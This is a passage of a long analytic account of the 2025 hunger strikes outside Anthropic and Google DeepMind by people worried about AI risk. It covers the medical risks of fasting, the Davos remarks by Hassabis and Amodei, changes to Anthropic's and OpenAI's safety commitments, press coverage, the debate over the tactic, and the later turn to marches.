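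The strikers kept in touch during their fasts. Reichstadter was expecting a call with Trazzi on 12 September, but told the visiting reporter that Trazzi had suspended his strike. The next morning, Reichstadter spoke to Sheremet by video. They compared ways of getting executives' attention and consoled each other. Reichstadter, who was older and had been fasting for almost a week longer, coached Sheremet on getting through the strike. He also told him the biblical story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

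Shadrach was also in contact with the others, and his interview with Reichstadter further publicised the San Francisco protest. But each man chose his own demand and decided when to stop. ThePrint's description of a chain of protests, each setting off the next, is more accurate than calling them an organised international strike.

### The danger to health and the duties of doctors

A long fast can kill or cause permanent damage, according to the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017), the main international guidance for doctors who treat people refusing food. The declaration distinguishes prolonged fasts from short ones, which it says rarely raise ethical problems, but does not specify how many days make a fast prolonged.

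The September fasts did not show how long a person can safely go without food. Trazzi, aged 29, fainted within a week, while Reichstadter, 16 years older, said on the ninth day of his protest that he was "holding up okay". A striker's own account of how he feels is also weak evidence, because malnutrition can impair judgement.

The danger continues after a fast ends. In a letter published by Medact, a British charity of health workers, medical groups described hunger strikers who developed Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disorder that can permanently destroy memory. Doctors who did not know how to treat people in their condition had force-fed some of them inadequately. The World Medical Association also calls for every caution when a striker starts eating again.

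Most of the declaration concerns prisoners. *Force-Feeding and Coercion* (Reyes, 2007) traces its 2006 revision partly to changes in the nature of hunger strikes, and the Medact letter attributes it largely to events at Guantánamo Bay. The association says that force-feeding a mentally competent striker is never acceptable, and it allows doctors to let a determined striker die rather than treat him repeatedly against his will. These questions did not arise in September 2025, because the strikers were free to go home and no jailer controlled their access to food or to a doctor. Their freedom also meant that no institution had a duty to examine them every day.

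Under the association's principles, which are still relevant here, doctors should explain the risks plainly and respect an informed refusal of food, and they must not put undue pressure on a striker to stop. The two doctors who advised Trazzi appear to have followed these principles, since they made a recommendation and he accepted it. UnHerd's columnist found it funny that a hunger striker would stop after learning that fasting was dangerous, since the columnist had thought "that was the point". But the association observes that hunger strikers rarely want to die, and Trazzi had never promised to fast to the death.

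Doctors must also establish that a striker is mentally capable of understanding what fasting may do to him and making an informed choice. One commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* thought Reichstadter's fast looked closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. His fear of AI is poor evidence of delusion, since Amodei had publicly expressed the same fear. Reichstadter had fasted for two weeks before, so he knew what the early stages were like, but he could not know from that how his body would respond to a month of fasting.

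The commenter also argued, with better reason, that attention to one hunger strike would encourage others to harm themselves in the same way, and reported the post to the forum's moderators on those grounds. Within two weeks three more men had stopped eating and Thomas Sorgen was considering it. Under the declaration, a decision to fast loses its moral force if it results from threats, coercion or peer pressure, and doctors should look for such pressure, especially when people strike together.

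The later strikers followed an example, but there is no sign that anyone pushed them into fasting. Trazzi stopped while two others were continuing, and thanked his supporters when he did. The greater risk was probably that posting a day count in public, and hearing friends on a video call say to keep going, could make it harder for a striker to stop than he expected. Reichstadter was the most exposed to this because he had tied the end of his fast to a meeting that only Amodei could grant.

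## Seeking an answer from the companies

Reichstadter wanted a meeting with Amodei, and Trazzi wanted a public statement from Hassabis. Neither got what he asked for during the fasts. In January 2026, both chief executives spoke publicly about slowing down AI development at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the organisers of the Stop the AI Race march presented these remarks as steps towards meeting the demand.

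### The response in September 2025

Anthropic made no public comment on the fast outside its building. Google DeepMind's communications director gave the press a general statement about the company's commitment to safety but did not address Trazzi's demand. No report mentions a reply from Amodei or Hassabis to the strikers' letters. Morgan's summary that neither company responded is therefore accurate with regard to the demands.

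Both companies had an obvious reason to stay quiet. A meeting would have taken very little of Amodei's time, but it would have shown that people could get one by refusing food, and the next striker might have asked for more. Similarly, Hassabis could easily have made the statement Trazzi wanted, but he would have appeared to make it under pressure.

Trazzi described employees as more sympathetic. When he released his documentary on 8 January 2026, he wrote in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". He did not name them in the post, say how many there were, or explain whether they supported the demand, the fast or only the fear behind it. The lack of names does not count against him, because employees had good reason to stay anonymous. But most of what is known about their reactions comes from Trazzi, who had an interest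 in showing that the protest had worked. No public evidence shows that any of them took the demand to Hassabis.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarises a half-hour panel on 20 January 2026 at which the two chief executives appeared together, moderated by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but would require coordination. He thought AGI was five to ten years away. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, perhaps a little longer, but said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline.

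When Amodei asked why the companies could not slow down to that timeline, Minton Beddoes told him he could just do it. Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. That, he said, would leave a contest between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out."

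Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis separately the same day. She said that some people had advocated a pause to give regulation and society time to adjust, and asked whether he would advocate one if he knew that every other company and country would pause. "I think so," Hassabis said. He said he had hoped since founding DeepMind that, as AGI approached, the world's best scientists would take the final steps together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. This needed international collaboration, he said, because it would be no use for one company, one nation or even the whole West to act alone. He added that such cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

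In *Michael Trazzi's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Trazzi announced that Hassabis had "finally agreed that he would pause if everyone else also paused". That overstates the answer. Trazzi had demanded a commitment about what DeepMind would do, but Chang asked what Hassabis would advocate. Her question also assumed that every country would pause and that Hassabis would know it, while Trazzi had asked only that the other major developers agree. In his answer, Hassabis described an international project that would finish building AGI, with more care and more people involved. One reader replied that this was weak agreement, since Hassabis had spent a minute and a half on an outcome that was not a pause.

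Another reader doubted that Hassabis had the power to make such a commitment, because DeepMind is no longer an independent laboratory and much would depend on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the shareholders. This problem affects the original demand as well as the answer. A promise from Hassabis would have carried moral weight among researchers, but Google could have overruled him.

Still, Hassabis could easily have rejected the idea, and he did not. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* treated his answer as a step beyond anything he or Amodei had said on the panel, and described both men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. *Open Thread 424*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that advertised the march, aptly said that Hassabis had "informally agreed to something like this in principle", and gave this as the reason the marchers were leaving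 Google DeepMind alone. By July the organisers had put Google on the route of their next march, which suggests that they too had come to want more than an informal answer.

Sources disagree about who said one much-repeated line from the panel. Near the end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everybody should hope AGI took longer, and one of the men replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." She told them they could do something about it. Transformer attributes the reply to Amodei, while the World Economic Forum's transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, attributes it to Hassabis. The difference matters little, as both had already said they would like more time.

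### How the organisers quoted Amodei

In its final invitation to the march, Stop The AI Race wrote that Amodei had said at Davos he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. In an earlier version, the group had written that Amodei would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. Amodei uses neither phrase in the panel transcript; the closest he comes is "work out". Amodei also spoke elsewhere in Davos that day, so the organisers may have been quoting another appearance, but they did not name one.

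If they meant the panel, "figure something out" is a fair paraphrase, but it should not have been in quotation marks. The earlier claim is harder to defend, because on the panel Amodei talked about slowing down to Hassabis's timeline and did not say he would agree to a pause.

The invitation also left out Amodei's plan for getting to a race with only two people in it. The campaign wanted Chinese companies to join a halt, whereas Amodei wanted to deny them chips so that the American companies could slow down without China's agreement. His plan would work only while the American lead lasted, and Hassabis told Chang that the best Chinese companies might be only six months behind. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) opened with Amodei's comparison of AI chips to nuclear weapons and Hassabis's view of China's progress, which were closer to the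 main points the two men had come to make. Amodei's two-man race also left out Altman and Musk, the other chief executives whom the marchers were about to address.

He had been blunter in a podcast interview before Davos, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, where he called a pause "just not possible". He cited the same foreign adversaries and the "many trillions of dollars of capital" he faced whenever he proposed even modest restrictions. He preferred to look for safety measures that would slow the technology only a little. If AI could bring economic growth of 10% a year, he suggested, society might accept 9% and use the difference to buy insurance against the risks. His remarks at Davos were consistent with this position, since he wanted more time but did not offer to stop.

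### Anthropic's promise to pause

The organisers next claimed that Anthropic had "quietly dropped its own commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous". Anthropic had made such a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk that it first published in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards as models' capabilities became more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

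That promise did not depend on what other companies did, but in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic made its promises to delay depend on its rivals' actions. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still sets out the steps Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should take, but the company says there that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

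| Policy | Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to February 2026 | Its safeguards are not adequate for the next level of capability | Pause until they are, whatever rivals do |
| From February 2026 | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
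| From February 2026 | It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it can |
| From February 2026 | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

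The organisers left out these remaining promises, one of which comes fairly close to what they were asking for. If every rival stopped while Anthropic had a highly capable model, or was about to have one, Anthropic would clearly be in the lead and would have to delay until it could make a strong case for safety. But by "highly capable" Anthropic means roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Below that level, it could continue development even if everyone else had stopped. Anthropic would also decide whether the conditions applied and could resume once its own safety case satisfied it, so the promise falls short of the conditional pause the marchers wanted.

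In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

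Only the last of these reasons bears directly on whether a company can keep such a promise. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is usually a reason for more caution, and Anthropic said that it had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. Its complaint was that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting anyone else to act. The old policy called for a pause when a model needed safeguards that no single company could provide, but Anthropic no longer thought pausing made the world safer if its rivals kept going.

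The word "quietly" is the weakest part of the organisers' claim. Anthropic announced the change on its website, and an employee defended it in a long post on the forum LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the Wall Street Journal ran a story headlined "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Two days before the march, Trazzi deleted the word from one of his posts after a reader objected to it, and linked to the employee's defence, but the word stayed in the invitation.

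Another reader thought the word was deserved, because the release came during a public conflict with the US government that was bringing Anthropic very good press. A third said the news had not yet peaked, and offered to bet at five to one that nobody had planned the timing. A milder complaint has better evidence. Anthropic's announcement never uses the word "pause" in about two thousand words, and a reader who did not know the old policy could finish it without realising that the company had given up a promise to stop.

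Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who followed the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. This was awkward for Anthropic and also for the marchers, who were asking three chief executives for another voluntary promise. A month earlier, Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution, had withdrawn one because it had become too hard to keep alone. A conditional promise should be easier to keep, since it applies only when rivals have stopped too, but a company could still withdraw it before then.

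### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The organisers also wrote that OpenAI had already promised in its charter to drop out of the competition if a rival laboratory was nearer to AGI. In the 2018 charter, OpenAI worries that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

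The organisers' summary omits two important points. First, OpenAI would have to stop competing only if the leading laboratory shared its values and took safety seriously, and the charter names no outsider to decide whether it does. Second, OpenAI's researchers would keep working, but to help the leader finish. The clause would replace a race with a joint project, which is closer to Hassabis's CERN than to a pause.

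By January 2026, the charter's example of a trigger was plausible. Amodei's forecast implied that somebody might well build AGI within two years, so a person who trusted Anthropic's values could argue that OpenAI should already be helping it. On Hassabis's forecast of an even chance by 2030, the trigger was still some way off. OpenAI kept competing with both companies. When a company's promise depends on a disputed forecast and on its own opinion of its rivals, it can easily decide that the time to act has not come.

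The clause was still in force when the organisers cited it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised OpenAI's change of corporate structure, lists the commitment in its *November update* as surviving the restructuring along with the rest of the charter. But in April 2026, a month after the march, OpenAI published new principles. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, these principles don't mention stepping aside for another project and imply that OpenAI will put staying competitive first if it has to.

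### Whether the hunger strike led to Hassabis's answer

In the early version of the invitation, Stop The AI Race described the September demand, reported that Hassabis was now open to it, and added, "Public pressure works." The organisers removed that sentence from the final version. They still mentioned his answer and then immediately wrote that a conditional pause had been "the main ask" of their protest at DeepMind, so readers could infer the connection.

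No source connects Hassabis's answer to the hunger strikes. He did not mention them to Chang, and she attributed the idea of a pause only to "some folks", which could have meant the signatories of the 2023 open letter or anyone who had called for a pause since. The timing allows a connection, as he spoke 120 days after Sheremet's last day outside DeepMind and twelve days after Trazzi released his film.

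Hassabis had also been saying similar things for some time. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, seven months before the hunger strikes, he told Axios that norms and rules for AI were becoming more necessary as AGI approached, "but it has to be international". He said he had not signed the 2023 letter because a pause was no use unless the whole world joined in, including China, and asked who would have monitored it. Chang asked him to imagine that everyone would pause and that he would know it, which removed both objections. His "I think so" was what one would expect from his earlier views, even if there had been no hunger strike.

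One of Hassabis's old objections to a pause applies even if everybody pauses. He had argued that a long pause might make things worse because chips and data centres would keep improving, and when it ended someone at home might have enough computing power to build what only the largest companies could build before. He may have changed his mind about this by January 2026, or he may not have thought of it during a quick answer on stage. If he did change his mind, the protest is one possible influence among many.

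The campaign might instead have influenced the question. A reader told Trazzi that he probably deserved some "Shapley" for it, meaning a share of the credit under a formula from game theory. The Shapley value is the average of what a contributor adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If either the fasts or some other campaign for a pause would have been enough to make Chang ask, she would have asked without the fasts, but the formula would still give each campaign half the credit.

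So the fasts could deserve some credit for the question even if Chang would have asked it without them. But they deserve credit only if they could have prompted her to ask, and the reader offered no evidence that she had even heard of them. An account from Chang of why she asked, or from someone at DeepMind of what Hassabis had discussed with his staff, would be much better evidence than the dates.

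## Winning press coverage and answering critics of the tactic

Neither Amodei nor Hassabis gave the strikers what they asked for that September, so the case for the fasts depends largely on the attention they drew. Reporters wrote about Reichstadter within days. Almost as quickly, people who shared his fear of AI argued online that this was the wrong kind of attention or that a hunger strike was the wrong way to get it.

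### What reporters wrote

Futurism, an online technology magazine, published its first article on the third day of Reichstadter's fast. Business Insider published a news report and then Trazzi's essay, and SFGate, a San Francisco news site, reported from outside Anthropic on 9 September. The San Francisco Standard and The Epoch Times published interviews with Reichstadter in mid-September, the latter by Zhou. In Britain, The Telegraph ran Matthew Field's article "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google". *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025) summarised that article for a technology blog. Morgan also mentions coverage by The Verge, and Trazzi mentions Sky News in the announcement of his film.

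| Date in 2025 | Report | Description of the strikers | A point the strikers got across |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 September | Wilkins, Futurism | "Anti-AI activist" | AI is already doing serious harm, and the race threatens worse |
| 8 September | Business Insider, news report | "Activist"; "former AI safety researcher" | Public statements by company heads could lead to a coordinated pause |
| About 9 September | Trazzi, Business Insider essay | "Former AI safety researcher" | AI that automates its own development could escape human control |
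| About 9 September | SFGate, in Briefly | A man who had run a jewellery business | AI could gradually displace people from governments |
| About 10 September | Wilkins, Futurism | "Anti-AGI protester" | No company has a practical plan for controlling what it hopes to build |
| 14 September | The San Francisco Standard | "Activist"; "former AI researcher" | Anthropic should use its resources to seek an international halt |
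| 15 September | Zhou, The Epoch Times | "Former Florida jewelry business owner" | Somebody will get round the safeguards on a model that can design bioweapons |
| By 6 October | The Telegraph, in Murrell | "Doom prophets" | The companies are endangering ordinary families |

Reporters mostly let the strikers explain their reasons. Reichstadter told SFGate that AI could endanger people without a sudden disaster, by taking over the work of public institutions and using up resources that people need to survive. He did not oppose every use of AI, and told Business Insider that "great things could be done with very limited systems." In the same report, Trazzi argued that if enough company heads met his demand and said publicly that they would stop when the others did, "then you get global coordination around a pause."

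The articles explained what the strikers feared but also gave readers reasons to think the fear misplaced. Wilkins wrote on the third day that scholars of policy and technology thought AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came. In their view, talk of a race helped large companies keep investors interested, frighten regulators and win defence contracts. Murrell suggested that job losses, mass surveillance and deepfakes might be better reasons to protest against AI companies.

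The most common mistake was about Reichstadter's connection to Stop AI. Business Insider introduced him as its founder without mentioning that he had left, and Wilkins wrote that he was fasting as part of the group. The mistake was easy to make, since Futurism credited its photograph of him on the ninth day partly to Stop AI, and the comment that Trazzi probably wrote under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* also describes him as a member. The reports agree that he was 45.

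Mistakes about the demands mattered more. In the summary above its news report, Business Insider wrote that both men were demanding a halt to AI development, and quoted Trazzi's condition only near the end. The summary above Trazzi's essay also left out the condition. The San Francisco Standard made the opposite mistake by giving Reichstadter the same conditional demand as Trazzi, then listed his actual, unconditional demands further down. Its headline described the men as "calling for an end to AI". Anyone who read only the headlines and summaries would have thought that Trazzi wanted DeepMind to stop alone, a demand he had taken care not to make.

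Counting articles exaggerates how much original reporting there was. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, by midian182 on TechSpot, for example, retold Business Insider's story under the tag "WTF?!". But Reichstadter did well for one man with a folding chair and a chalkboard, since at least five outlets spoke to him themselves.

Other hunger strikers that year got less coverage. Media@LSE's *The UK media's silence on the Palestine Action activists' hunger strikes* (2025) searched a newspaper archive for mentions of a strike by jailed activists, the largest in Britain since IRA prisoners went on hunger strike in 1980–1981. It found 12 mentions in mainstream British newspapers between 20 October and 10 December, including four in The Guardian and two in The Telegraph. The comparison is rough without a matching count for the AI strikers, but British newspapers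 evidently do not report a hunger strike at length just because it is large or long. The AI strikers had the advantage that any journalist could walk up to them or call them, and that their subject was already in the news.

Press coverage continued after the fasts ended, though the strikers had little control over its focus. Morgan first contacted Reichstadter in the months afterwards. In her long profile, published in February 2026, he described how he came to fear AI, but much of it was about the disappearance of his co-founder, Kirchner. In April, Goldman mentioned the fast in an article about the questions facing protest groups after an attack on Sam Altman. The hunger strike had made Reichstadter one of the best-known AI protesters, so he was an obvious person to mention when the news about them got worse.

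### The argument over the tactic

Samin, who also objected to Trazzi's demand, thought the tactic was a mistake. In a post on the forum LessWrong during the fasts, he praised the strikers' courage but said he wished they had not started. He argued that a hunger strike can be very powerful when it has a just demand, a target who must either give in or look like a villain, a wise strategy and a group of supporters. He did not think these strikes met that standard. He had talked to Reichstadter before the fast and got the impression that Reichstadter was doing it because it felt like the proper thing to do, which Samin called "vibe-protesting".

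Trazzi answered that most of the criticism applied to Reichstadter's strike, not the one in London. Samin agreed, but the two went on to argue about the London strike.

Samin criticized the demands mainly as unrealistic rather than unjust, arguing that no AI company would grant them because a few outsiders had stopped eating. Trazzi thought DeepMind could grant what he asked for, and Hassabis's answer at Davos four months later suggests that Trazzi had judged him fairly well. But someone who finds a demand acceptable may still see no reason to accept it from a hunger striker, and the second part of Samin's test concerns that reason.

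Beautiful Trouble's *Hunger strike*, an entry in a handbook for activists, calls the mechanism a "decision dilemma". If the striker wins public sympathy, the target must either concede or look like a heartless villain who let a brave person suffer. Trazzi denied casting Hassabis as a villain and asked Samin for evidence. Samin replied that anyone who does not want the public to see the target as a villain should not use a hunger strike. Another reader asked whether every protest implies that its target is doing something wrong. Samin thought hunger strikes were different because other protests can attack a particular decision without trying to make people think the other side is evil.

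Samin had the stronger argument. Trazzi treated Hassabis as a reasonable man who might well agree, which made his demand easier to accept but gave up most of the pressure that a fast can exert. The companies' silence also did them little harm. One participant observed that a chief executive looks unfeeling if he says nothing while people starve outside his office. That is true, but most of the reporters who noted the silence gave it a single sentence.

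A person who had spoken to Trazzi before he began made a related objection from game theory. They argued that DeepMind should ignore Trazzi whether he was unwilling to die or actually died, and that his death would deprive the cause of someone who could have done more for it alive. This is a good argument against trying to compel a company by threatening to starve to death, but Trazzi made no such threat. Fasts with a limit are an old form of protest. According to The Irish Times, Gandhi always announced the length of his protest fasts in advance and strongly opposed hunger strikes to the death, which he saw as attempts to put moral pressure on the state. Sheremet's fast, which had an upper limit, was closer to Gandhi's practice than Reichstadter's open-ended one.

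Trazzi's strategy was partly to set an example, in case the fast could not force DeepMind to act. By the same person's account, he reasoned that if he fasted, others might too. In the comment on Anthropic, which another participant says Trazzi wrote a few hours before starting his own fast, he predicted that one strike would probably lead to others outside other laboratories, and he then helped bring that about. One critic thought that encouraging others to join made matters worse. If the newcomers were also unwilling to die, they would add no pressure, and if they were willing, Trazzi would have drawn them into more danger than he accepted himself. Trazzi told Samin that he had thought hard about why the strike would do good, and offered to explain his reasoning in person outside DeepMind's office.

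The strikers' defenders on the forum cared more about publicity. They wanted the public and politicians to be able to discuss the risk of extinction without embarrassment, and thought almost any attention would help if it was not hostile. Samin replied that people also pay attention to lunatics and crackpots. He believed the public needed to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why they think so, whereas a hunger strike shows only that somebody is very frightened.

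The coverage supports each side in part. Business Insider and The San Francisco Standard both reported Geoffrey Hinton's warnings alongside the strikers', and Field pointed out in The Telegraph that company heads had encouraged these fears while investing hundreds of billions of dollars, so readers learned that the strikers were not alone in their fear. But the label "doom prophets" and UnHerd's joke about the striker who went home for a snack were the kind of coverage Samin worried about. During the fasts, Samin said he would change his mind to some extent if any of the reports went viral in the United States with a good message. By then Trazzi could cite two pieces in Business Insider and three interviews in 24 hours. The American coverage that followed was respectable, but it came mainly from technology and local news outlets, and there is no sign that any one report spread much further.

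On the question of supporters, Trazzi answered that all kinds of people had encouraged him in the street, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. Another participant was sceptical at first but became more favourable after learning that Trazzi had reported conversations with sympathetic people at DeepMind. Samin said that some DeepMind staff already put the chance of AI destroying humanity higher than Yudkowsky did, and he doubted that a hunger strike would change what they were doing, though he accepted that it might start conversations among them. Such conversations could matter eventually, but by supporters Samin meant a group able to keep up the pressure after the striker starts eating again, and the strikers had no such group in September 2025.

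On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, the commenter who thought Reichstadter's fast was closer to self-harm than to protest also predicted that hardly anyone would notice it. The commenter argued that AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and that Anthropic was not even the best-known company neglecting it. The commenter therefore expected the fast to reach only people who already agreed, and suggested that its hidden purpose might be to show loyalty to other radicals. Another commenter, who had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, thought people in these circles dismissed protest too readily, but was unsure whether the evidence applied to hunger strikes.

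The prediction about reach was wrong. Most readers of SFGate, The Telegraph and The Epoch Times don't spend time on forums about AI risk. It is much harder to say whether the articles persuaded any of them, since coverage only shows what people had the chance to read.

### Research on whether hunger strikes succeed

Samin said he would bet that people who understand how movements achieve their goals would think poorly of these strikes. Researchers generally view hunger strikes rather favourably, but have mostly studied strikes against governments.

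*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) compared hunger strikes around the world from 1906 to 2004. It drew its cases from The New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news, and examined who used the tactic, where, when and why. It found that hunger strikes were widespread, typically small and brief, and "relatively successful tactics against the state". The September fasts were also small, and most were brief. But they targeted companies rather than the state, and "relatively successful" is too vague a finding to predict any particular striker's chances.

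Collecting cases from the press also creates a bias, because a strike that wins concessions is more newsworthy than one that fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 hunger strikes win concessions, and that newspapers report 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Press reports would then include 24 successes and 14 failures, a success rate of 63%, more than double the true one. Strikes that end in death also attract reporters, which biases the rate downward, so the actual size of the error is hard to know.

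Scanlan has been more emphatic with journalists. In The Nation's *Starving for Justice*, he says that no target wants to be responsible for a death, and that once a campaign reaches this level "concessions are typically won". But if the fear of a death is what wins concessions, his remark is of little help to strikers who do not intend to die. Of the four men, only Reichstadter left open whether he intended to die.

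*Achieving justice by starvation* (Hagesæter, 2014), a master's thesis at the University of Bergen, also used strikes that the media had reported, and sorted them by four outcomes: concession, surrender, death and forced end. It then used a statistical model to estimate how features of the strike and the political system changed the likelihood of each outcome. Coalition governments were more willing to make concessions, and strikers had slightly better chances in non-democracies. States also learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. These findings don't transfer easily to Anthropic, which is a company, not a government. The four outcomes also fit the 2025 strikes poorly. Trazzi's fast would count as a surrender, and perhaps Sheremet's would too, though he stayed as long as he had promised.

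These cases differ most from the September fasts in what the target has to do. A prison must respond to a hunger strike because it controls the striker's food and medical care and is responsible if he dies. A brutal response may turn the public against the prison, an effect that the political scientist Gene Sharp called "political jiu-jitsu" and that Scanlan and colleagues link to hunger strikes. Anthropic could leave Reichstadter on the pavement, and he gave it no reason to treat him harshly. Trazzi seems to have understood this, because he expected more debate inside Anthropic if security guards threw Reichstadter out, but Reichstadter went home of his own accord.

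A striker who is not in prison also has a weaker claim that he has no other way to be heard. Scanlan and colleagues found that hunger strikes appeal to the powerless and emerge where people have few political opportunities. Trazzi had a podcast and film-making skills, and he could lobby politicians in both Britain and the United States, as other campaigners were doing. He and Reichstadter might answer that nobody outside the companies has any real power over decisions that could kill everyone. That is a reasonable complaint, but it is harder to show in a photograph than a prisoner's powerlessness.

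Some hunger strikers outside prison get an answer. When employees of the health-care company Kaiser Permanente went on hunger strike in 2025, a senior vice president told Michigan Public (2025) that the company found it "very disturbing" and was eager to return to the bargaining table. Kaiser needed its employees back at work and already had negotiations with them to resume, but Reichstadter had neither advantage. A fast by Anthropic's own researchers would be a much closer parallel and would probably embarrass the company much more.

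Elected officials also find it harder to stay silent. In 2016, hunger strikers in San Francisco wanted Mayor Ed Lee to dismiss the police chief. Lee replied publicly that they had a right to protest but that he would not dismiss the chief, and the chief said he had no intention of resigning, according to KQED's *San Francisco hunger strike against police violence* (2016). Reichstadter did not get even a refusal from Amodei.

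The research most supports the AI strikers' tactic as a way of mobilising third parties, which Scanlan and colleagues identify as a significant part of how hunger strikes work. The strategy study *Prison hunger strikes in Palestine* similarly treats media engagement as crucial, because it can increase public support and make acts of solidarity more visible. By this reasoning, a fast that wins nothing from its target can still be useful if it brings in people who go on to act. The three men who began fasting after Reichstadter are some evidence of this, though three is a small number from which to expect a movement.

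### Trazzi's documentary

In September Trazzi had told Samin that it was too early to judge the strikes and offered to discuss them again at the end of the year. He wanted Reichstadter's fast to get credit for its consequences, including the strike in London. Samin agreed to talk again and suggested that Trazzi post any predictions in advance. A third participant scheduled an email to remind them both on 20 December.

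Trazzi answered publicly on 8 January 2026 by releasing a 22-minute documentary on YouTube. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* he called it the best follow-up he could give Samin to explain why he had gone on hunger strike, and "the main impact we had". Trazzi was one of the strikers and made the film partly to argue that they had been right. It is therefore a good source for their motives and their understanding of the protest, but a weaker one for the protest's effects.

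The written announcement lists two results, press coverage and support from DeepMind employees. Both were already visible in some form in September, when Samin said that neither was enough. Trazzi recalled being "pretty confident" that the DeepMind strike would be net positive, but he gave no earlier prediction that readers could compare with the outcome. The fasts had provoked debate, but three months after he posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had no comments from Samin or anyone else.

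## Moving from fasts to marches

After his fast, Trazzi spent about three months making a film with a small team at Mox, the San Francisco venue that hosted the premiere. By February 2026 his group was inviting people to march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the same city. Trazzi explained several times why he wanted people to march, but in his announcements he did not say why he had given up fasting.

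### The reasons the organisers gave

In the first version of its invitation, Stop The AI Race presented the march as the next step after the protest at DeepMind. Hassabis had said he was open to a conditional pause, so the group was now "bringing that same ask" to Altman, Musk and Amodei. This explains the change of targets but not the change of method, since Trazzi could have put the same question to Amodei by fasting outside Anthropic, as Reichstadter had done.

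Trazzi did not think the fasts had failed, either. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, he told the backers of his documentary that its main impact had been Hassabis's answer at Davos. Friends at DeepMind had sent him many comments after the release, so he assumed that people inside the company had watched the film and that this had either put pressure on Hassabis or led to Chang's question. He offered no other evidence. The film had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of viewing, or less than two minutes per view, though a few attentive viewers at DeepMind could have mattered more than the average. If Trazzi believed that a fast and a film about it had influenced a chief executive within four months, he had a good reason to fast again, which makes the change of method harder to explain.

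Two days before the march, Trazzi (2026) gave a further reason for holding it, writing in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that it came after Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause. The removal made the demand more pressing but probably did not prompt the march. Anthropic's new policy took effect on 24 February, and the organisers' first invitation, which already gave the date and route, did not mention it.

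In July, Trazzi came closest to making a general case for marching when he announced another march and recommended several texts to readers who wondered why. In one of them, *You should come to the AI protest*, Ronak Mehta (2026) argued that outside pressure would help people inside companies and governments get the resources they need to bring about a pause. Mehta also warned that if all the worried people stay home to protect their own standing, nobody will be left to voice those private worries in public. A march can show such people that others share their worries.

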